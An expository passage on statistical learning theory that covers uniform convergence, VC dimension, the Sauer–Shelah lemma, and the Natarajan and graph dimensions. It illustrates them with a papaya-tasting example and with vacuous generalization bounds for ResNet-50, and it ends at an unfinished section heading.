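# Uniform convergence, the Natarajan dimension and deep networks

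## Why a guarantee must cover every classifier the learner could choose

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. A program that sorts photographs may do very well on the pictures used to build it and much worse on new ones, and the theory tries to establish when the two results must be close. The oldest general method is uniform convergence, which requires them to be close simultaneously for every rule the program could have ended up with. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, trace the first result of this kind to Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli in the 1930s. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a theory of learning on the idea around 1970. Counting the rules is enough if there are finitely many. Otherwise, a subtler measure of size has to replace the count, such as the VC dimension for two labels,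 or the Natarajan dimension or one of its relatives for more. Deep neural networks, which have millions of adjustable weights, are difficult for this approach to handle.

A small example best shows why a guarantee for one rule must also cover every other rule the learner could have chosen.

### Learning about papayas

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from color and softness which ones taste good. The newcomer buys n papayas, tastes them all, and records each one's color, softness and taste. A *classifier*, or *hypothesis*, is any function that takes a papaya's color and softness and returns a label, here "tasty" or "not tasty". Its *loss* on a papaya is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *training error* is the average loss over the n tasted papayas. The *true error* is the probability of a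 wrong label on a new papaya from the same source, and the *generalization gap* is the true error minus the training error. The newcomer can calculate any classifier's training error but cannot observe its true error.

The two are connected by the assumption that every papaya, old or new, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. The distribution can be anything, and the newcomer need not know it, but it must stay the same. If the first papayas came from one orchard and tomorrow's come from another, none of the theorems below applies.

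An obvious strategy is to pick a classifier with the lowest training error, which theorists call *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). If the learner can choose any classifier, ERM may do no better than tossing a coin. Suppose it picks a classifier that returns the recorded label for each papaya in the sample and "not tasty" for everything else. The training error is zero, but if half the island's papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, the true error is one half. So before seeing any data, the learner has to fix a *hypothesis class* H, the set of classifiers it may choose from. For papayas, H might contain every classifier that gives the label "tasty" inside some upright rectangle in the plane of color and softness and "not tasty" outside it.

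In the *realizable* case, some classifier in H makes no errors. This often fails to hold, since two papayas of the same color and softness may taste different. The *agnostic* case drops this assumption, and the learner only has to come close to the best classifier in H. The *sample complexity* is the number of examples the learner needs to reach error at most ε (in the agnostic case, at most ε above the best in H) with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner is allowed to fail with probability δ because a sample can be unrepresentative. For example, on an island where 70% of the papayas are good, the newcomer might still taste only bad ones.

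### A single classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose first that there is nothing to choose. The newcomer arrives with one rule, picked up from a fellow passenger on the boat, and wants only to check it. For this rule each tasting is a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the share of wrong tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray from the underlying probability:

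P( |training error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ by at most √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.014. It doesn't depend on the distribution of papayas or the complexity of the rule. This is also why a held-out test set works, because a classifier finished before anyone looks at the test set is fixed in advance with respect to those examples.

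### The luckiest of a thousand

A learner, by contrast, picks the classifier after looking at the data. In *Is Learning Feasible?*, Abu-Mostafa (2012) uses coins to show what goes wrong. A fair coin tossed ten times has a 1/1,024 chance, about 0.1%, of coming up heads every time. With 1,000 fair coins tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one shows ten heads is more than 60%.

Suppose that, before the newcomer tastes any papayas, someone creates 1,000 classifiers, each by flipping a coin to label every possible papaya. Each classifier has a true error of about 1/2. The newcomer then tastes ten papayas and applies ERM. More often than not, at least one of the 1,000 classifiers labels all ten correctly, so ERM returns a classifier with a training error of 0 and a true error of about 1/2. Yet for any particular one of the 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of so large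 a gap between training error and true error by 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%.

This does not contradict the inequality, whose proof requires the n losses to be independent, each with an average equal to the true error. Those conditions hold for a classifier fixed in advance but not for the luckiest of 1,000, because the newcomer picked that classifier for its low losses on these ten papayas. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem as a dependency between the choice of a hypothesis and the estimate of its quality.

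The standard solution is to bound the largest gap in H, as Alquier (2021) explains step by step in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. The chosen classifier's gap cannot exceed the largest one, so the bound covers that classifier whether the learner picked it by ERM, by some other procedure or arbitrarily. This is uniform convergence. Its drawback is that the bound must also hold for all the classifiers that no sensible learner would ever pick.

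### What a finite class costs

For a finite class the largest gap is easy to control with the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Call a classifier misleading if its training error and true error differ by more than ε. Each member of H, taken by itself, is fixed in advance, so by Hoeffding's inequality it is misleading with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Adding up over all |H| members,

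P( some h in H is misleading ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

|training error − true error| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so the bound is √(17.5/20,000), about 0.03. This is just over twice the bound of 0.014 for one classifier, because the number of classifiers enters only through its logarithm. Alquier describes this logarithm as the increase in the bound that comes from having to learn which predictor is best. NYU Tandon's *PAC learning primer and error bounds* (2022) adds that, up to a constant, it is the number of bits needed to single out one member of the class.

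The union bound is fairly tight for the coin-flip classifiers. With 100 papayas instead of ten, the formula limits the gap to 0.23 for a class of 1,000, and the most accurate of the 1,000 on the sample will typically get about 66 labels right, a gap of 0.16. These classifiers err independently of one another, so many of them are rarely misleading on the same sample, and adding the probabilities only slightly overestimates the chance that at least one is misleading. In most classes that people use, the classifiers don't err independently. Two nearly identical rectangles are misleading on almost exactly the same samples, and the union bound counts those samples twice.

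Uniform convergence also justifies ERM. Suppose that every classifier in H has a training error within ε/2 of its true error. Then the classifier that ERM picks has a true error at most ε/2 above its training error. That training error is no higher than the training error of the best classifier in H, which is at most ε/2 above the best classifier's true error. So the true error of ERM's classifier is within ε of the lowest in H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough in the agnostic case.

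In the realizable case, a shorter argument gives a smaller bound. A classifier with true error above ε labels n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The union bound then gives a sample complexity of at most ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a million classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, the agnostic formula gives 14,004 examples and the realizable one gives 337.

The theorem does not guarantee that the chosen classifier is good, because it holds for any finite H, however badly H suits the problem. NYU Tandon's notes give the example of linear classifiers on highly nonlinear data, where training and true error will agree closely but both will be high.

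### Where the proof breaks

The class of all rectangles is infinite, and for an infinite class the derivation fails at the step that adds up probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality gives every rectangle the same positive allowance, 2 exp(−2nε²). However large n is, infinitely many equal positive numbers have no finite sum, and a probability that is "at most infinity" might be anything. (Unequal allowances can have a finite sum if the class is countable, a possibility that Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, puts to use.)

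But rectangles are learnable, so the failure is in the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set the argument that works as an exercise. Suppose that a true rectangle separates the tasty papayas from the rest, and that the learner returns the smallest rectangle enclosing all the tasty papayas in the sample. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so errors can occur only in the margin between them. Along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, we mark off a strip into which a new papaya falls with probability ε/4. If the sample has a papaya in each of the four strips, the margin lies within the strips and the true error is at most ε. The sample misses a given strip with probability at most e^(−εn/4). Applying the union bound to the four strips, instead of to infinitely many rectangles, shows that the sample misses at least one strip with probability at most 4e^(−εn/4). This is no more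 than δ once n reaches 4 ln(4/δ)/ε, which is 351 papayas for ε = δ = 0.05.

ERM does fail on some other infinite classes. One is the class of all lists that label some finite set of papayas "tasty" and everything else "not tasty". For every possible sample, this class contains a classifier that memorizes it perfectly, and ERM may choose that classifier no matter how much data it has. The rectangles and the lists are both infinite classes, so the number of classifiers can't explain why ERM works on one and fails on the other. For two labels, the difference is their VC dimension.

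### The objection from finite precision

Every class of networks used in practice is finite, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with W weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16W) different classifiers, so the finite-class theorem applies.

The objection is correct, and for small models it is useful. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call it the "discretization trick" and recommend it for rough estimates. A rectangle is defined by four numbers, so at 64 bits each, ln|H| is at most 256 ln 2, or about 177. If the machine can store the true rectangle, the realizable formula gives 3,609 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. That is about ten times the 351 that the strips gave, but still practical. They also point out a weakness, which is that the answer depends on how the machine represents numbers. At 32 bits, the required number of examples drops to 1,835, even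 though the papayas are the same and the rectangles have barely changed.

For deep networks, the trick gives useless numbers. The running example from here on is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The *resnet50* documentation page for PyTorch, a widely used software library, lists 25,557,032 weights and 1,000 labels, such as "tench" and "goldfish". The data come from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers use only for checking. The network therefore has about 20 weights for every training image. PyTorch offers two trained versions, which mislabel 23.9% and 19.1% of the validation images.

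Independent sampling is an idealization here. The organizers gathered the photographs through search engines and paid people online to verify them. They took the training images from the existing collection and gathered more for validation. The validation set has exactly 50 images per label, while the training set has between 732 and 1,300. We keep the assumption anyway because it favors the bound.

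With 16-bit weights, ln|H| is at most 16 × 25,557,032 × ln 2, or about 283 million. Dividing by 2n, about 2.56 million, gives 111, and the square root is 10.5. (The term ln(2/δ) is too small to matter, and the number of labels does not affect the bound because the loss is still 0 or 1.) So the true error of a trained ResNet-50 is at most its training error plus 10.5. This bound gives no information, because an error is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

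Theorists call such a bound *vacuous* because, although true, it adds nothing to what we know without data. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misclassify handwritten digits with probability less than 500%. With 1,000 equally common labels, even an error bound of 0.999 would be vacuous, since random guessing has that error rate.

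Rounding each weight to fewer bits still leaves the bound above 1. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, suggests rounding every weight to 8 bits, provided that the rounded network still does almost as well on the training set. For ResNet-50, this lowers the bound from 10.5 to 7.4, and a single bit per weight would lower it to 2.6. Getting below 1 would require about one bit for every seven weights or, at 16 bits per weight, a training set of 142 million images.

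The actual gap is at most about 0.25, far below the limit of 10.5 from weight counting. If we treat the weaker of PyTorch's two versions as one fixed classifier and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 50,000 validation images, its true error is within 0.6 percentage points of 23.9%, with 95% confidence. Researchers do compare networks on these images, so the choice of network may not be fully independent of them. But even if someone had picked this network as the best of a million finished ones, the finite-class theorem would widen the margin only to 1.3 points. The gap can't exceed the true error, because training error can't be negative.

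## How infinite classes are controlled by counting labelings

In the finite-class theorem, every classifier in H adds to the bound, even if it labels the sample exactly as another classifier does. But n papayas allow at most 2ⁿ different labelings, so in an infinite class, infinitely many classifiers must label the sample identically. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, found a way to count the labelings instead of the classifiers. Their results are about how often random events occur, and they apply here when the event is that a given classifier mislabels a papaya. The event's probability is the true error, and its frequency in the sample is the training error.

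### Growth and shattering

The *growth function* G(n) of a class is the largest number of different labelings that its classifiers produce on any n inputs. Suppose the newcomer judges papayas by softness alone, and H contains every classifier that gives the label "tasty" below some threshold of softness and "not tasty" above it. If n papayas are lined up from hardest to softest, each threshold labels the first k "tasty" and the rest "not tasty", where k can be any number from 0 to n. So G(n) = n + 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. The memorizing lists of the last section can label any finite set of papayas "tasty" and the rest "not tasty", so their growth function is 2ⁿ, the maximum possible with two labels.

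A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it produces every possible labeling of them. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that finding one shattered set of d inputs is enough to prove that the dimension is at least d. Proving that it is no higher requires showing that the class shatters no set of d + 1 inputs.

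Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold can label a single papaya either way, but no threshold can label the softer of two papayas "tasty" and the harder one "not tasty".

Intervals, which label a papaya "tasty" if its softness is between two limits, have VC dimension 2. Given two papayas, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. Given three, it can't contain the hardest and the softest without containing the middle one.

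For half-planes, we bring back color as a second feature. Each classifier draws a straight line through the plane of color and softness and labels everything on one side "tasty". Any three papayas that don't lie on one line can be labeled in all eight ways. A line can separate any one of them from the other two, and either side can be the tasty one, which gives six labelings. A line with all three on the same side gives the other two. No four papayas can be labeled in all sixteen ways. If one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, any half-plane that contains the three corners also contains it. Otherwise the four are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, so no line separates one diagonally opposite pair from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3.

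The upright rectangles of the last section have VC dimension 4. A rectangle can include any subset of four papayas placed at the left, right, top and bottom corners of a diamond. For five papayas, *Understanding Machine Learning* considers a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest one. Any rectangle that contains these also contains the rest, so no rectangle can include them and exclude the others.

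### One parameter, infinite dimension

In these four examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters: one threshold, two ends of an interval, three coefficients for a half-plane, and four sides of a rectangle. This equality does not hold for every class. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* works through a well-known counterexample, the classifiers sign(sin(ωx)), which have infinite VC dimension but only one parameter, ω. They return +1 where the sine wave is above zero and −1 where it is below.

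This class shatters the inputs 2π/10, 2π/100, 2π/1,000 and so on, for as many as we like. For any choice of labels, we can find an ω that produces them by writing a decimal number from right to left. The last digit is always 1. The digit to its left is 1 if the first input has the label −1, and 0 if it has the label +1. The next digit to the left does the same for the second input, and so on. ω is half of the resulting number.

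For example, the labels −1, +1, −1 give the number 1011, so ω = 505.5. Multiplying ω by the three inputs gives 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Since the sine repeats every 2π, we can subtract even multiples of π, which leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π. The sine is negative between π and 2π and positive between 0 and π, so the labels are −1, +1, −1.

This works for any number of inputs and any labels. Multiplying ω by the j-th input shifts the decimal point to put that input's digit in the units place. The digits to its left add a multiple of 10π, which doesn't change the sine. The digits to its right add at most π/9, which is too little to change the sign. The sign therefore depends only on the units digit, which gives the label we wanted. Hence the VC dimension is infinite.

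The parameter ω in effect stores the labels, and each further input requires another decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits. Storing labels for arbitrarily many inputs therefore takes unlimited precision. Shattering d inputs requires at least 2^d different classifiers, so a finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|. If a computer stores ω in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 classifiers, and its VC dimension is at most 64.

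The number of parameters can also be far larger than the VC dimension. If we define a threshold as the sum of a thousand adjustable numbers, the class has a thousand parameters but VC dimension 1.

### The ghost sample

Counting labelings is not enough by itself to fix the proof from the last section. Two rectangles that agree on all n sampled papayas have the same training error, but they may disagree elsewhere, so their true errors, and therefore their generalization gaps, can differ. Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with this by replacing the true error with the error on another finite sample.

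Suppose the newcomer also buys and tastes a second batch of n papayas from the same source. This batch, called the *ghost sample*, exists only in the proof.

Suppose that some classifier h is misleading, with its two errors more than ε apart. The ghost papayas had no part in singling out h, so with respect to them h is a classifier fixed in advance, and its error on them is probably near its true error. If n is at least 2/ε², Chebyshev's inequality (a cruder relative of Hoeffding's) puts the two within ε/2 of each other with probability at least one half. In that case, h's errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. It follows that

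P( some h in H is misleading ) ≤ 2 P( for some h in H, the errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2 )

The true error has now disappeared, and the right-hand side involves only 2n papayas.

Next, we pair each training papaya with a ghost papaya, toss a fair coin for each pair, and swap the two if it lands heads. All 2n papayas are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping changes none of the probabilities. (Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all rearrangements of the 2n examples. Zhao uses random swaps, which shorten the calculation.) We can therefore draw the 2n papayas first, hold them fixed, and treat the coin tosses as the only source of chance.

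If a given classifier mislabels both papayas in a pair, or neither, swapping them doesn't change its error on either sample. If it mislabels exactly one, the coin flip determines which sample receives the error. One sample ends up with many more errors than the other only if far more of these flips land one way than the other. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/8).

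Now the union bound works. With the 2n papayas fixed, any two classifiers that label all of them alike have the same errors before and after every swap. Infinitely many classifiers thus fall into at most G(2n) groups, and we add up one probability for each group. Together with the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, this gives the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

P( some h in H is misleading ) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8)

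This bound replaces the number of classifiers in the finite-class formula, 2|H| exp(−2nε²), with the number of labelings, but its exponent is 16 times smaller in magnitude.

### From exponential to polynomial growth

The new bound is useful only if G(2n) grows slowly enough that its product with the exponential factor shrinks as n grows. If a class produces all 2²ⁿ labelings, the product grows with n for every ε up to 1, so the bound is useless.

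A class of VC dimension d has G(n) = 2ⁿ for n up to d. Beyond d, the definition says only that at least one labeling is missing. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* says that nearly all of them soon are:

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For n above d, the sum is at most (en/d)^d, a polynomial in n of degree d, where e is about 2.718. The table compares the number of conceivable labelings with the growth functions of intervals and half-planes, and with the lemma's upper bound for a class of VC dimension 10.

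| Inputs n | All labelings, 2ⁿ | Intervals (dimension 2) | Half-planes (dimension 3) | Limit for dimension 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 67 | 112 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 382 | 616,666 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,051 | 9,902 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |

A class with finite VC dimension can produce all 2ⁿ labelings of some set of n points until n exceeds that dimension. At dimension 10, it may miss as few as one labeling of 11 points, but it produces less than one in 10¹⁶ of the labelings of 100 points. Beyond that, doubling n multiplies the upper bound on the number of labelings by roughly 2¹⁰, whereas it squares 2ⁿ. A growth function either equals 2ⁿ for every n or stays below a polynomial, so no class has one that grows like 2^√n.

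The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. Dropping the last input from the labelings that a class of VC dimension d produces on n inputs leaves shorter labelings, some of which come from two longer ones that differ only on the last input. The number of labelings on n inputs is therefore the number of distinct shorter labelings plus the number of those that come from two longer ones. The distinct shorter labelings shatter at most d of the n − 1 inputs. Those that come from two longer ones shatter at most d − 1, because adding the last input to any set they shatter gives a larger set that the original labelings shatter. If the lemma holds for n − 1 inputs, it bounds both counts, and the two bounds add up to the bound for n by the rule that builds Pascal's triangle.

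Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a slightly weaker version of the lemma, with a polynomial of degree d + 1. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, Norbert Sauer found the lemma while answering a question of Paul Erdős, and Saharon Shelah, with Micha Perles, needed it for mathematical logic.

### The rate

Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

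|training error − true error| ≤ √( 8 (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

For the upright rectangles, with 10,000 papayas and δ = 0.05, this is 0.18. For thresholds, whose growth function we know exactly, it is 0.11. Uniform convergence for thresholds is Glivenko's theorem, where the subject began.

These bounds are weak. If we treat a rectangle as four 64-bit numbers, the finite-class theorem gives a bound of 0.095 for 10,000 papayas, about half the VC bound of 0.18. But the VC bound stays the same however many bits the machine uses. The constants will also matter later, because even without the δ term, the VC bound drops below 1 only when n reaches about 44 times d.

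Some of this looseness comes from the proof. A more careful argument removes the logarithm and leaves a gap of order √(d/n) for fixed δ, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. *Understanding Machine Learning* states the result as a sample complexity. In the agnostic case, the number of examples needed is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors that are the same for every class. This is also a lower bound, so no proof or learning rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In the realizable case, ε replaces ε² and a factor of ln(1/ε) may multiply d.

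### The fundamental theorem

For two labels, the VC dimension decides completely whether a class is learnable. The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* says that the following are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for H.
- Every ERM rule learns H.
- Some rule learns H.

The result is the same whether "learns" refers to the realizable or the agnostic case. We have already seen most of the proof. The ghost-sample argument and the Sauer–Shelah lemma show that finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence. Uniform convergence makes ERM succeed, so at least one learning rule succeeds.

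No rule can learn a class H of infinite VC dimension. For every n, H shatters some set of 2n inputs, meaning that it produces every labeling of them. Let these inputs be equally likely, and let coin tosses fix their correct labels. Some classifier in H then makes no errors. But after n examples the learner has seen at most half of the set, and the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest. On average, it will be wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its expected error is at least 1/4. *Understanding Machine Learning* likens this problem to the worthless explanations of someone who can explain every phenomenon.

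The theorem implies that if any method can learn a two-label class, plain ERM can too. This fails for some other learning problems, including some classes with more than two labels.

The event "some h in H is misleading" can combine uncountably many events, and probability theory doesn't assign a probability to every such combination. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed that this one has a probability. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) proved in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* that some such assumption is necessary. Their class is a chain of nested sets, much like the thresholds, so its VC dimension is 1. The largest set contains every possible input. All the others have probability zero, but no event of probability below 1 contains all of these smaller sets. They describe a learning rule that always fits its sample perfectly. When the correct label is positive everywhere, this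 rule can still return a set of probability zero, which is wrong on almost every new input. For every sample size, no event of probability below 1 contains all the samples that lead to this failure. Earlier examples had relied on extra axioms of set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis.

This is not a practical concern for people who train networks. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) showed that the ghost-sample proof is valid in the realizable case whenever the label is a Borel function of the parameters and the input together. Any ordinary formula with finitely many real parameters satisfies this condition. Gupta also formalized the main results in the proof checker Lean.

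### A worst case over all distributions

In this theory, a class counts as learnable only if one sample size works for every distribution of the data. A finite VC dimension is therefore a strong guarantee, since the learner can rely on it without knowing anything about the distribution. An infinite or very large VC dimension is much weaker evidence that learning will fail, because it means only that for each sample size there is some distribution on which the learner does badly.

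Suppose the VC dimension d is larger than the number of training examples n. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* is to prove that, for any learning rule, there is a distribution on which its average error exceeds the lowest error in the class by at least (d − n)/(2d). With d = 20n, that is 0.475, barely better than random guessing. But this distribution puts all its probability on a shattered set and labels it at random, and photographs of tench and goldfish are not distributed or labeled that way.

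The same class may be easy to learn on other distributions. If the island's papayas come in only ten combinations of color and softness, no class can produce more than 2¹⁰ labelings on them, and uniform convergence holds even for the memorizing lists. The second half of the 1971 paper gives the exact condition for a single distribution. The condition uses the average logarithm of the number of labelings that the class produces on n randomly drawn inputs. Uniform convergence holds for that distribution if and only if this average, divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. Unlike the VC dimension, this quantity depends on the distribution, which the learner doesn't know.

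Two later measures of capacity depend on the data or the classifier's confidence. *Rademacher complexity* measures how strongly the errors of the best-matching classifier in H correlate with random signs, +1 or −1, assigned to the training examples, on average over the signs and over samples from the actual distribution. As Zhao explains, the gap is at most twice this complexity plus √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ. A class that can fit every labeling of typical samples has complexity of at least 1/2, which makes the bound vacuous. The *fat-shattering dimension* applies to classifiers that output a real number and use its sign as the label. To shatter a set at scale γ, the class must be able to produce outputs at least γ above or below some fixed reference values, in every combination. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, by Bartlett,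 uses this dimension to bound the true error of neural networks. Two-layer networks with any number of units but a limit on the size of their weights can have infinite VC dimension, yet their fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. However, Bartlett's bound also counts a training example as an error if the output has the right sign but a magnitude smaller than γ.

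## The Natarajan and graph dimensions for more than two labels

The VC dimension applies only to classifiers with two labels, and ResNet-50 has 1,000. The most direct way to extend it to k labels is to count n inputs as shattered if the class produces all kⁿ labelings of them. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* calls the resulting quantity the Steele dimension, which doesn't determine whether a class is learnable.

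Suppose the newcomer now sorts papayas into "unripe", "ripe" and "overripe", and H contains every function that uses only the first two labels. No classifier in H labels a papaya "overripe", so H fails the test on even a single papaya and gets dimension 0. Yet H is the class of all two-label functions with an unused third label added, and no rule can learn it if there are infinitely many possible papayas. In the proof that no rule learns a class of infinite VC dimension, learning fails because the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the labels of unseen inputs. Two possible labels per input are enough for this to happen, even if the label set contains more.

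### Two ways to shatter a set

In 1989, B. K. Natarajan introduced two definitions that build on this idea. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) states them side by side.

A class H *N-shatters* a set S of inputs if there are labelings f₁ and f₂ of S that differ on every input, such that for every subset T of S, some classifier in H agrees with f₁ on T and with f₂ on the rest of S. The *Natarajan dimension*, d_N, is the size of the largest set that H N-shatters.

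A class H *G-shatters* a set S of inputs if there is a labeling f of S such that, for every subset T of S, some classifier in H agrees with f on every input in T and disagrees with f on every other input in S. The *graph dimension*, d_G, is the size of the largest set that H G-shatters. Like the Natarajan dimension, it is infinite if there is no largest shattered set.

The definitions differ in what they require on inputs outside T. N-shattering requires the classifier to return a particular alternative label on each of these inputs. G-shattering allows any label other than the reference label, and the choice can vary with T. Therefore, if H N-shatters a set, it also G-shatters that set with f₁ as the reference labeling, so d_N ≤ d_G.

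With two labels, both definitions reduce to VC shattering. If f₁ and f₂ differ on every input, f₂ must be f₁ with all its labels flipped. A function that differs from f on an input must return the other label there. In both cases, taking T to be each subset of S in turn gives every labeling of S exactly once.

The two labels in N-shattering can vary from input to input. Suppose the newcomer judges ripeness by softness alone, with two adjustable thresholds. Papayas below the first are "unripe", those between the two are "ripe", and those above the second are "overripe". Let the candidate labels be "unripe" and "ripe" for a harder papaya, and "ripe" and "overripe" for a softer one. The thresholds can produce all four combinations, so the Natarajan dimension is at least 2. If both papayas had the same two candidates, one combination would give the harder papaya the riper label and the softer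 papaya the less ripe one, which no pair of thresholds can do.

No three papayas can be shattered. The riper candidate for the hardest papaya must be no riper than the less ripe candidate for the middle one, or some combination would be out of order. The same holds for the middle and softest papayas. The candidates would therefore need at least four levels of ripeness, but there are only three, so the Natarajan dimension is 2.

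### Four functions that separate the two dimensions

The dimensions can differ even for a tiny class. Let there be two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four labels, ∗, a, b and c. The class contains four functions, whose outputs on (x₁, x₂) are (∗,∗), (a,∗), (∗,b) and (c,c). We can draw each function as a marked cell in a grid, with its label for x₁ giving the column and its label for x₂ giving the row. (The grid leaves out the column and the row that would be empty.)

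| | x₁ gets ∗ | x₁ gets a | x₁ gets c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₂ gets ∗** | ● | ● | |
| **x₂ gets b** | ● | | |
| **x₂ gets c** | | | ● |

The graph dimension is 2. Take (∗,∗) as the reference labeling. There are four subsets on which a function might have to agree with it:

- Both inputs: (∗,∗) agrees on both.
- Only x₁: (∗,b) agrees on x₁ and disagrees on x₂.
- Only x₂: (a,∗) agrees on x₂ and disagrees on x₁.
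- Neither: (c,c) disagrees on both.

So the class G-shatters both inputs, and there are no others.

The Natarajan dimension is 1. The class N-shatters x₁ alone, since x₁ can get ∗ or a. To N-shatter both inputs, it would need two labels for x₁ and two for x₂ in all four combinations, which would be marked cells at the corners of a rectangle in the grid. The only labels for x₁ are ∗, a and c, so any two of them include a or c. The columns for a and c have only one marked cell each, but a rectangle needs two in each of its columns, so the class cannot N-shatter both inputs.

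The four-function class is the smallest interesting case of a family that Daniely and colleagues describe. For m inputs, the class has one classifier for each set A of inputs, which returns the set's name, "A", on inputs in A and ∗ on the rest. In the four-function class, a, b and c are the names of {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₁, x₂}. With the all-∗ labeling as reference, the class G-shatters all m inputs, so its graph dimension is m. But any label other than ∗ identifies the classifier and so fixes the label of every other input, which keeps the Natarajan dimension at 1. Since the class uses k = 2^m labels, its graph dimension is log₂ k times its Natarajan dimension.

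### Natarajan's lemma

The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the growth function of a two-label class. Its counterpart for k labels, *Natarajan's lemma*, shows that a class of Natarajan dimension d produces at most n^d k^(2d) labelings of n inputs.

*Understanding Machine Learning* leaves the proof as an exercise with a hint. As in the two-label case, the proof is by induction on the number of inputs. Remove the last input from every labeling. A shorter labeling may come from several longer ones, which differ only in the last label. If it comes from r longer ones, then r is at most 1 plus the number of pairs among them. The number of longer labelings is therefore at most the number of shorter ones, plus, for each pair of labels i and j, the number of shorter labelings that can be extended by both i and j. Those in the second group have Natarajan dimension at most d − 1, because we could add the last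 input, with i and j as its two candidates, to any set they N-shatter. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the induction gives

number of labelings ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1)·[k(k − 1)/2] + … + C(n,d)·[k(k − 1)/2]^d

For k = 2 there is one pair, and this is the Sauer–Shelah lemma. For any k, the sum is at most n^d k^(2d).

For more than two labels, even the sharper sum is loose. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) gives an example with two inputs, where a class of Natarajan dimension 1 is a set of marked cells in a k-by-k grid, no four of which form the corners of a rectangle. The sum allows k² − k + 1 marked cells, or 999,001 of the million cells for k = 1,000. But a classical theorem of Kővári, Sós and Turán limits the number to the order of k^1.5, which is about 32,000 here. There is a bound that is exact for every k, but it uses the DS dimension, which the next section introduces.

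Natarajan's lemma is still sharp enough to limit how far apart the two dimensions can be. Suppose a class of Natarajan dimension d G-shatters g inputs. It must produce at least 2^g labelings of them, one for each subset T. By the sum above, it produces at most (e·g·k²/(2d))^d. Taking logarithms to base 2 and writing r for the ratio g/d, we get

r ≤ log₂ r + 2 log₂ k + log₂(e/2)

Since log₂ r grows much more slowly than r, this inequality limits r, and for every k from 2 upward the limit is at most 4.67 log₂ k. Hence

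d_N ≤ d_G ≤ 4.67 log₂(k) d_N

Daniely and colleagues credit this result to a 1995 paper by Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi, Haussler and Long. For 1,000 labels, the graph dimension is at most 47 times the Natarajan dimension. The family of set names shows that the factor log₂ k is necessary, though a smaller constant might be enough.

### How many examples uniform convergence needs

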